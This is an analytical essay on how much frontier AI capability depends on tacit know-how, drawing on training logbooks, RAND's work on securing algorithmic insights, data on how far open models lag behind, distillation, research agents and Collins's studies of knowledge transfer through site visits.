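Engineers call a sudden jump in the error a loss spike. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but some ruin the model unless someone intervenes. Meta's engineers mostly handled them by hand when training OPT-175B, as the logbook Meta published in 2022 shows. When the error kept rising, they returned to a checkpoint where certain internal readings still looked healthy, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They also lowered the cap on the size of adjustments to the model from 1.0 to 0.3.

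Software now does much of this work. In the *K2-Horizon* project, a program read the recent error values every half hour. If the error stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarted the job from the last checkpoint before the trouble. Anyone can copy these thresholds, but they suit only one range of error. After the team changed the data partway through the run, the error averaged between 0.98 and 1.10 even when nothing was wrong. Healthy training would often have met the first condition, so somebody had to know that the thresholds needed changing.

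The software also couldn't determine how far back to go. Near step 199,555, the error on the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the software returned to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those failed within a few steps. The run got past this point only after returning to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later it got stuck again. The software restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times, and going back another 500 steps solved the problem.

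The K2 Team had deliberately set no limit on these repeats, because engineers can see from repeated failure at one step that somebody has to choose an earlier checkpoint. The team published no rule for choosing between 500 steps and 3,500. The choice may call for judgment, or the engineers may have just gone further back until something worked. In the second case, most of what a newcomer needs to know is to go further back when a restart fails at the same place.

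Another reason not to credit experts with too much foresight is that even an experienced engineer would not have seen a spike coming by watching the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch pulls on the weights. The team found that it rose only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun.

Test scores can mislead as well. While the K2 Team was training its model with 3.7 billion parameters, scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a general knowledge test and about 15 on a mathematics test, with no spike in the error. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint. SmolLM3's shortfall was much smaller, but it came from a fault, the shared seed, that justified starting again. A team that had learned to ignore bad scores would have missed that fault, though reacting to every bad score would waste a lot of training.

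### Broken machines

OPT-175B trained on about a thousand chips for two months. Foreman recounts that engineers restarted the job by hand 35 times and took more than a hundred machines out of service. The job probably also restarted automatically 70 or more times. According to a reading of the logbook titled *opt 175b*, the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, on 16,000 chips. Foreman reports 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and software recovered from 99% of them without help. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time training. The percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but the change is large. In four years, Meta went from a job that needed constant attention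 from its engineers to one that recovers from most failures automatically, on about thirty times as many chips.

Foreman's team had a similar experience on a smaller system. One Friday evening a job stopped producing output, with no error message. After half an hour, a program shut the job down, replaced the machine it identified as the likely cause and restarted the job, so nobody had to come in. Anyone who sets up such a program first has to distinguish faults that go away on a second try, such as a brief network failure, from faults that come back, such as a damaged data file. Foreman has published a chart that sorts common faults this way.

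Some faults still take skill to find. A chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied how such faults affect models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The corruption could look like harmless noise, but it could also cause spikes or permanently distort the weights. An engineer who sees a spike therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether the data, the settings or a chip caused it.

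In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, about one in twenty of the total. The engineers traced all of them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous, and the engineers worked backwards from those weights to the machine that held them. They then automated part of this work too, with a tool that runs the same short training exercise on a machine several times and checks whether the results differ.

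Larger clusters bring problems that smaller ones hardly have. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and spend 10 of those minutes restarting, so the cluster would be training only 44% of the time. They divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when one group fails, the others can keep training while it recovers. This raises the figure to 80%. Meta has published the method, although other companies would presumably have paid for it.

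### Whether to start again

After a serious fault, a team can carry on, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start over. To choose, it compares the training it would throw away with the harm the fault would do by the end of the run. The amount of lost training is easy to look up, but forecasting the harm depends on having seen how other runs turned out.

Hugging Face expected that continuing the SmolLM3 run would produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. Half the weights had poor starting values, and no later change of settings would fix that. Restarting would waste only about a trillion of the 11 trillion tokens, so the team started again. The choice would have been much harder if the team had noticed the fault after 9 trillion tokens.

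Readers of a technical report seldom learn about such decisions, because the published error curve usually shows only the version that was kept. The K2 Team also counted the spikes on stretches of training that it discarded. In the first phase of training its largest model, these made up 184 of 267 spikes, so the final curve leaves out more than two thirds of them. Over the whole run, the team went back 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, and the longest of these returns discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

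### Reinforcement learning afterwards

The finished model can continue text but is not yet good at carrying out tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialized versions of its largest model this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, and merged them into a single model.

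The order of the training steps matters more than an outsider might expect. When the team applied its mathematics training to a late checkpoint of its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety, a failure called entropy collapse. If all the attempts are alike, their scores give no basis for encouraging one behaviour over another. The team got around this by alternating mathematics and coding training for two rounds. For two somewhat larger models, it found that coding training worked better on a copy already trained on mathematics.

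Someone could mention either finding over coffee and spare another team some failed attempts. But the K2 Team also wrote that this was the stage where its recipes differed most between model sizes. A host's tip about reinforcement learning may therefore fail on a participant's model, and the participant would need enough skill to tell whether the tip or its own software was at fault.

### Four classes of know-how

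Outsiders can read much more about training than they could a few years ago. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online guide, lists public logbooks of large runs from 2021 to 2023 and recommends them as among the best sources on unstable training. The K2 Team has gone further and published its code, pre-training data and logs. Public accounts of hardware failures cover clusters of up to about 100,000 chips, but the fullest account of settings and decisions is *K2-Horizon*, whose largest model took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to pre-train, a fiftieth of a run of 10<sup>26</sup>.

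The know-how that a host could pass on falls into four classes, according to what keeps it from outsiders.

| Class | Examples | What passing it on takes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The batch sizes and learning rates of K2-Horizon; the causes of failure on Meta's 32,000 chips; SmolLM3's seed fault | Reading |
| Written but secret | The host's code and settings; its list of failed trials; the scores of its earlier models at each stage | Access to the files, or a person who has read them and repeats the contents |
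| Unwritten but sayable in a sentence | "Go further back if a restart fails at the same step"; a warning that a data program slows down on long runs | One conversation, if somebody asks or thinks to mention it |
| Acquired only by practice | Deciding which small trials to trust; suspecting a fault when the error curve looks healthy; forecasting whether a damaged run is worth finishing | Repeated work on real training jobs |

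The examples of unwritten know-how all come from teams that later wrote them down, so they are probably easier to explain than whatever remains unwritten. They also show how quickly unwritten know-how can become public. Only people at Hugging Face knew about the seed fault until the company published its guide, and now anyone can look it up.

A piece of knowledge can also belong to several classes. A host may keep its list of failed trials in a secret file, but an engineer can repeat the most important line from memory. Keeping the file from delegates would then protect the details and the less important lines, but not necessarily the most important one.

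Practice is the hardest class of know-how to get from outside. Hugging Face describes training as a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year. It also says two or three people with enough computing power could probably now pre-train a model like Llama 3. If that is right, a state needs only a few people with this skill for the main run, and hiring them may be easier than learning from a host.

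### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

Companies and governments have so far worried more about the second and third rows of the table, since these hold what a thief could steal or a careless employee could give away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, covers them most fully. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These may concern the main training run, later stages such as reinforcement learning, or how the finished model is run. The definition leaves out model weights, raw data and anything already public.

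RAND considers these insights valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Someone who steals a method, rather than the weights of one finished model, can use it to improve every model they train afterwards.

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread over many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention code, configuration files, design documents, messages between colleagues, slides for senior managers and the memories of staff. Some insights even appear in marketing material. The same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, an internal document and its developers' memories, so securing the document alone does not protect the recipe.

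Insights also vary in size. A complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code, more than anyone could recite. Other insights fit into a few lines of simplified code or a few sentences of conversation. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The researchers give the example of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Experts at their workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

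Ten experts attended the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. The workshop and a literature review led to a list of 44 ways to obtain insights without permission. The experts worried most about people, mentioning bribery, planted employees, and staff who say too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They judged several methods feasible for a lone amateur with a few days and a budget of $1,000.

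Small insights are so easy to carry that guarding a few important files is not enough. RAND's central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge among groups so that each person knows only what their job requires. A leak then reveals only part of the method. The researchers describe five levels of security and illustrate them with an imaginary company that has found a way to train models with much less computing. Dr Chen, a data specialist there, needs to know how the method depends on the mix of training data.

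At the first level, with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the second, the head of the training team gives Dr Chen only a summary. At the third, the teams have codewords and separate confidentiality agreements, and the summary goes through a channel that records every transfer. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, each copy carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient, and each team's files have their own encryption keys. At the fifth, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr Chen does not know who belongs to the other team.

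Even at the highest level, Dr Chen receives the summary, because she cannot do her job without it. The recipe stays secret, but she learns which kinds of data make it work well. Knowing this narrows the search, which might be very useful to a rival with a similar method. A host could write equally careful summaries for its participants, but would have to decide how much each summary gave away.

Compartments also make the host's own work harder. To find SmolLM3's fault, the engineers had to compare the design, the data and the software that divided the model between chips. If this knowledge had been split between three separate teams, the search might have taken much more than a day. RAND's researchers acknowledge that people working on AI often must combine insights from several areas. RAND expects the third level to cause noticeable inconvenience, and the top two to change how a company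 operates, with limits on travel and remote work. Its experts agreed that compartments were needed but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were justified.

The RAND study rests largely on the judgment of twenty people. It is good evidence of where insights could leak, but it does not measure how often they do. It is also about theft, whereas a participant's delegates would have permission to be in the room. Its useful point for a joint project is that an engineer who knows only one compartment cannot give away the others, even to a visitor she has befriended. Senior managers are harder to restrict because they need an overview.

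In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some "algorithmic secrets" worth $100 million could be just a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. He was asking the US government for more help against Chinese industrial espionage, which gave him a reason to choose a striking figure. But his point that valuable insights can be this small agrees with what RAND's experts said, and there is no obvious reason why a method that saves a large fraction of the cost of a very expensive run should need many lines.

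Hugging Face's repair was also a few lines long, but it was worth almost nothing to a team that had already set its seeds correctly. A few lines are worth $100 million only to someone who lacks them and can use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise note that a stolen recipe is of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, although the thief could still sell it to someone who has them. They add that methods for improving a finished model are often cheap, so even a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download. A state with few chips might therefore gain more from a remark about reinforcement learning than from one about the main training run.

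## How much of AI capability depends on unwritten knowledge

A host deciding how many seats to offer would like to know how much of its lead depends on unwritten know-how, which includes both tips that fit in a sentence and skills that take years of practice. Nobody can give a percentage, but several kinds of indirect evidence set rough limits.

### Why no percentage exists

Computing power, data, published methods, secrets and skill multiply one another's effects. A better method saves more money on a large cluster than on a small one, and a large cluster is of little use to a team that cannot keep a job running on it. A frontier model needs all five, so one could credit the whole model to each of them.

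Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the speed at which a developer improves its methods:

speed of progress ∝ L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>,

where L is research labour, by people or by AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. Doubling the labour alone speeds progress up by 46%, and doubling the computing power alone by 37%. Doubling both speeds it up by 100%. That is 17 points more than the two separate gains added together, and there is no correct way to divide those points between labour and computing. The exponents do not mean that labour accounts for 55% of progress, either. They describe how much a small increase in each would add.

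The share of a research speedup credited to AI depends on how AI's indirect effects are counted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half. They differ because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli counts the effect of that extra computing separately.

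Unwritten knowledge is even harder to isolate because the formula includes it in L, along with written secrets, hours worked, general ability and the output of AI agents.

### How far followers trail

Other AI developers trail the leaders by months, which suggests that frontier training does not depend mainly on skill that people can learn only by working beside the leaders' staff. If it did, other developers would probably stay years behind, since new weapons designers took about five years to become useful even when they worked alongside experts.

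Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones, whose owners sell only access. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days before that date. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Measured at each model's release, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with no obvious trend.

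How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3, the best open model at cybersecurity, seven months behind. A Mozilla report put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On another index, which Willison (2026) quoted on launch day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi scored 55, and only one model did better, with 58.

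Test scores can also make a follower seem closer to the leaders than it is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, so a single set of them gives a misleading history of the gap. The paper says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, although Raschka put it only about four months behind. It considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic's fortune. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

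Even so, these lags are too short for a follower to learn from a leader's finished model and then train its own. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as a plausible length for a training run. If Moonshot's run took about that long, the company had chosen most of its methods and started training before it could have seen Fable 5.1. It would have been running its own programme, slightly behind, with staff who already knew how to train a model at that level.

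They did this with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two other Chinese developers, together spent less than a tenth as much on computing in 2025 as Anthropic did. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power and the same labour would improve its methods at 35% of the leader's speed, and would need 6.6 times the labour to keep up. Some of the lag therefore comes from a shortage of chips, so less of it can be due to missing know-how. The shortage also means that followers must be getting a good deal of help from somewhere.

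### Distillation and other short cuts

One source of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described the most detailed report of Chinese companies doing this, which came from Anthropic. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. One of the accused companies made the closest follower in Raschka's comparison.

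Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages, mainly by supplying training data, but cannot copy a model wholesale. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind. She also mentioned hacking and disloyal insiders, but warned against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft, because the engineers there are "genuinely innovative".

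Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. When developers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, the saving was several-fold on a science test and far larger on a mathematics test, so a single test is a poor guide. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across broad sets of tests is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing but not close it. The benefit shrinks as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. A follower would also still need its own equipment for reinforcement learning, because a model learns some kinds of reasoning only from its own trial and error.

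Distillation complicates the use of lags as evidence because it passes on capability without the know-how that produced it. The follower's engineers get millions of worked answers from the leader's model, but they learn nothing about how the leader's engineers recovered from a loss spike or decided which small trials to trust. A short lag may therefore mean that the leader's know-how was easy to acquire, or that the follower managed without it. The difference matters a great deal to a host deciding whether to guard its engineers' conversations, though it hardly matters to a state that wants a capable model.

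The lag also shortens when a method is published, or when others simply know that it worked. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. The British bomb test had a similar effect in France.

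Some of the leading developers' results do not reach their competitors. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments must be aimed at new methods, but the companies could presumably skip many of the others if they had all of the leaders' results.

### What companies pay for people

Companies would have little reason to compete for experienced staff if anyone could learn the work from papers and code. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a rival, so the figure may be too high, but nobody disputes that Meta made very large offers that summer. Junior staff are also well paid. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000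 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies still pay about twice as much.

These sums are weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than they look, because a researcher's value rises with the size of the cluster. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and one person's judgment saves 1% of it, that person is worth $100 million a year to the company. The same person might be worth $1 million a year to a developer with a hundredth of the budget. So the pay again reflects the product of skill and computing power.

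A recruit also brings secrets, some of them only a sentence or two long. Toner told the senators that researchers frequently carry these in their heads from one employer to the next. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of a salary pays for the secrets and how much for the skill. But a new employee could reveal the secrets within a week, if the law and conscience allowed it. Companies usually spread large pay packages over several years, so they seem to expect most of the value to come from the recruit's future work.

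Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways that methods spread between developers, and researchers who change jobs often keep their old friends. But companies' willingness to spend the $100 million suggests that gossip doesn't convey most of what matters. A delegate would hear less than these friends do, and would have a minder in the room.

Companies founded by people who left older ones are a better test, because the founders take their skill with them but have to leave the files behind. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Investors evidently expect this to happen again. In 2025 Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, before it had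 released a product. However, Anthropic's founders also needed billions of dollars' worth of chips and hundreds of colleagues, and they had been practising at their own company for years by the time they caught up.

Chinese developers show that a team can learn without staff from the leading labs. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Few Chinese AI researchers return from American institutions, since most who go there stay, according to Epoch AI. The early nuclear states mostly sent their first scientists abroad for training, whereas DeepSeek seems to have relied mainly on published methods and its own practice. However, about a quarter of the DeepSeek researchers had spent time in the United States, and one person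 from the right laboratory can be enough, as with Merle Tuve's cyclotron.

### Rich developers that fell behind

Some companies have had plenty of chips but have not led in AI. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and designs its own AI chips, yet its Ergo model trails one from Moonshot, which has to work around American export controls. Epoch AI suspects that xAI got less out of the computing power it used for Grok 3 and Grok 4 than it should have. It also mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning its largest Llama 4 model. All three companies could buy the equipment, so something else was holding them back, and skill is an obvious candidate.

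A company with the necessary know-how may still trail the leaders because it started late, chose to optimize for price, or gave its chips to paying customers. Google invented the transformer and has some of the most experienced staff in the field, but its Gemini models were some way behind the leaders for much of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Google's engineers are unlikely to have lost their know-how in the spring and recovered it by autumn, so the timing of releases probably explains more of that gap.

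Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. So a developer that knows the right methods can reach the frontier with a training run that many rivals could afford.

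This mostly agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion in April that computing power was the biggest factor in who could compete, though the two seem to conflict if experiments are left out. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI notes that leading developers use most of their computing power on experiments, where they find better methods. Developers therefore need a large cluster to find those methods, but the final run can then be comparatively cheap. Anyone who learned the results without running the experiments would avoid the expense of finding them.

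Kaplan's account can only set an upper limit on how much of this algorithmic progress is unwritten, because it covers every method that helped, including ones in published papers and in Anthropic's own code. A little evidence suggests that a good part of the progress is easy to put into words. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material was already in writing, so Anthropic evidently thought that a few pages of facts and figures could help its rivals.

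Kaplan's own figure is also useful to rivals. A rival that had believed frontier models required several times more computing now knows that large savings are possible, but not how to make them. The figure also matters for joint projects, because the draft treaty in Forethought's plan bans unapproved training only above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models would have been well below that limit.

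### When an agent has the skill

Companies increasingly hand research work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

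The 79% figure is striking because watching a training run used to be a good example of a skill nobody could write down. But most runs look healthy most of the time, and a watcher who handles ordinary conditions well could still miss a fault like SmolLM3's shared seed, which left the error curve looking normal. We don't know how serious the other 21% of cases were.

The success rates measure how difficult a task is for an agent, which overlaps only partly with how tacit the skill is. The 25% therefore doesn't mean that serving models takes more tacit knowledge than training them. Code is about as explicit as knowledge gets, but the code for serving models may be hard to write because it has to run fast on particular machines. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not come purely from better agents.

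*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days' worth of research output for each day a human researcher worked. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but a team that would rather lose 40% of its staff than its agents must already be getting much of its skilled work from them.

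A skill moves from a person to an AI agent in stages. An engineer who delegates a job has to explain what counts as trouble, and she corrects the agent when it misses something. The company can keep her instructions, her corrections and the records of past runs, and train the next agent on them. In time the agent may recognize a bad training curve about as reliably as she does. The rule she uses may still be unstated, and nobody can read it off the agent's weights, so the knowledge remains tacit in Polanyi's sense. But the weights are a file that the company can copy in hours, so a new team can use the knowledge without spending years beside an expert.

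A participant's potential gain then depends less on whom its delegates meet than on which agents its engineers may use. Public models can also monitor a training job, so a state with no experienced team can already buy some of the skill by renting them. The host's internal agents may well be better, especially if the host has trained them on records of its own failures. A participant that could run such an agent on its own training job would benefit from the host's skill without acquiring it, as the young physicists at Livermore benefited from the designers' skill. Forethought's plan offers outside countries restricted use of models, and whether that use extends to AI research could matter more than a board seat.

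If the host keeps its best agents to itself, however, its lead may grow. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to speed up their own research this way faster than their competitors can. Delegates would also learn less from the staff, since engineers who seldom watch a run themselves can tell them less about it.

### Catching up and leading

Companies that already train large models have come within about three to seven months of the best public models without a seat on the leaders' boards. Part of that lag comes from having fewer chips. Know-how that only the leaders' staff have would therefore probably save such a developer months at most, as long as it can also distil from the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped distillation, the know-how would save more time, but nobody has measured how much.

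Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach the same performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer whose methods were three months behind the leader's could match it with 30% more computing power, and one seven months behind would need 83% more. Methods probably improve faster now, which would raise both figures, but a rich state could still make up for a lag of this size if it could buy the chips.

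These numbers come from companies that succeeded, so they leave out developers that gave up before releasing anything. They also don't cover a state with a new cluster and no experienced engineers. Amazon's lag suggests that chips and money alone are not enough to match the best developers, and Amazon had far more practice than such a state would.

Other developers' knowledge is less useful for leading than for catching up. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distil from, and no rival has yet shown which of its ideas will work. Epoch AI considers inventing new methods the only direct way for a developer with little computing power to overtake the leaders, since copying and distillation mainly help it catch up. High pay and the struggles of wealthy companies that lag behind both fit the view that judgment helps decide who leads among companies with enough chips, although well-kept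 secrets could also explain both. Hearing that a method failed might save a participant a month in reaching the level the frontier was at some months earlier. To overtake the host, the participant would need people or agents able to choose the next experiment, and enough chips to run it.

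## What site visits pass on

The delegates in the opening case tour the host's main site once a year. Within minutes they could see facts such as how many machines the hall holds, and a visitor who knows the field will notice more. They could also get answers from the people they meet, but useful answers depend on knowing what to ask, which people often learn only by failing at home first. The skill itself takes weeks or years of practice, which a guided tour leaves no time for, though delegates could start to learn it if the host let them work beside its engineers.

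### A laser nobody could build from the papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced how a new gas laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The TEA laser worked at normal air pressure, while other gas lasers worked at no more than about half that pressure. It was also small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The Canadians announced it early in 1970, after two years of secrecy, and many papers on it followed.

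Nobody Collins spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he recalled that people who worked only from articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved someone moving for a long period, such as a visiting fellow or a student. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls.

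One visit was often not enough, and groups whose lasers failed had to call or visit again. Even the most open hosts could leave out something important, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory gave its visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought a conversation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

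Hosts who wanted to protect something rarely refused a visit. Some showed only part of the equipment. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works because visitors seldom ask about details that seem unimportant. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Engineers at a joint AI project could treat delegates the same way, and the delegates might leave thinking they had seen everything.

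The most helpful British laboratory was a government defence establishment so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. A host with a long lead may likewise talk more freely than one with a rival three months behind. Openness also took a lot of the hosts' time. One of the Canadian inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that demand for his lectures and appearances halted his own development work for a year.

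The study also suggests that a state would learn more by sending an engineer than a diplomat. Two people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. A diplomat who takes careful notes for the engineers at home would be in much the same position as these go-betweens. An engineer could herself use what she saw, and would know what to ask next.

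Collins chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so his laser study probably overstates how much science in general depends on visits. Groups could also develop the same device independently. The British defence establishment and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

### Three weeks with a sapphire crystal

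Collins later studied a case in which the people receiving the know-how were already experts, and described it in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in a sapphire crystal die away extraordinarily slowly. The slower the decay, the higher the crystal's quality factor, or Q. The Russians had measured values up to 400 million, while groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland had never got above about 50 million. These groups needed to know who was right, because sapphire looked like the best material for the mirrors of future gravitational wave detectors.

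In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in the Glasgow laboratory for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying to match the Russian result with it. They hung it in 20 different ways but never got a reading much above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

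Checkhov returned in June 1999 with another crystal. He and the Glasgow physicists spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week and measured a Q above 100 million, the first such measurement in the West. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated it at Stanford without any Russians present, so the skill had passed to him. Passing it on had taken three weeks of working together, spread over a year, with a good deal of failure in between.

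The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and measure how fast the vibrations fade. Any energy that escapes through the thread makes the reading too low. Checkhov used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, and fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire. He also pumped air out of the chamber for only half as long before each trial, which let him make more attempts, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. The Glasgow physicists used to accept a reading if they got it several times in one morning, but Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed it.

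Some of this was already in print in a book by the Moscow group, which recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. The book also had a diagram showing a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch. Nor could readers learn from the book how much fat was enough. In a run that Collins watched, a Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease on the crystal and thought there was slightly too little. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and discovered that only some people had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease they had used.

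Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. The last column of the table gives a possible example of each from a training job.

| Kind of knowledge | In the sapphire experiment | Possible equivalent in a training job |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: hosts keep it back, or papers have no room for it | Pumping for half as long in trial runs | A short cut for testing new settings cheaply |
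| Mismatched salience: the two sides pay attention to different details, so nobody asks or tells | The very short thread | A data program that slows down only on long runs |
| Ostensive: someone has to point at it or show it | How much grease is enough | What a worrying error curve looks like |
| Unrecognized: the host does something important without knowing that it matters | Part of what made the thread and the greasing work | A default in old software that happens to prevent a fault |
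| Uncognized: people absorb it as they do their first language | None, since both groups already thought like physicists | A team's shared sense of which risks are worth taking |

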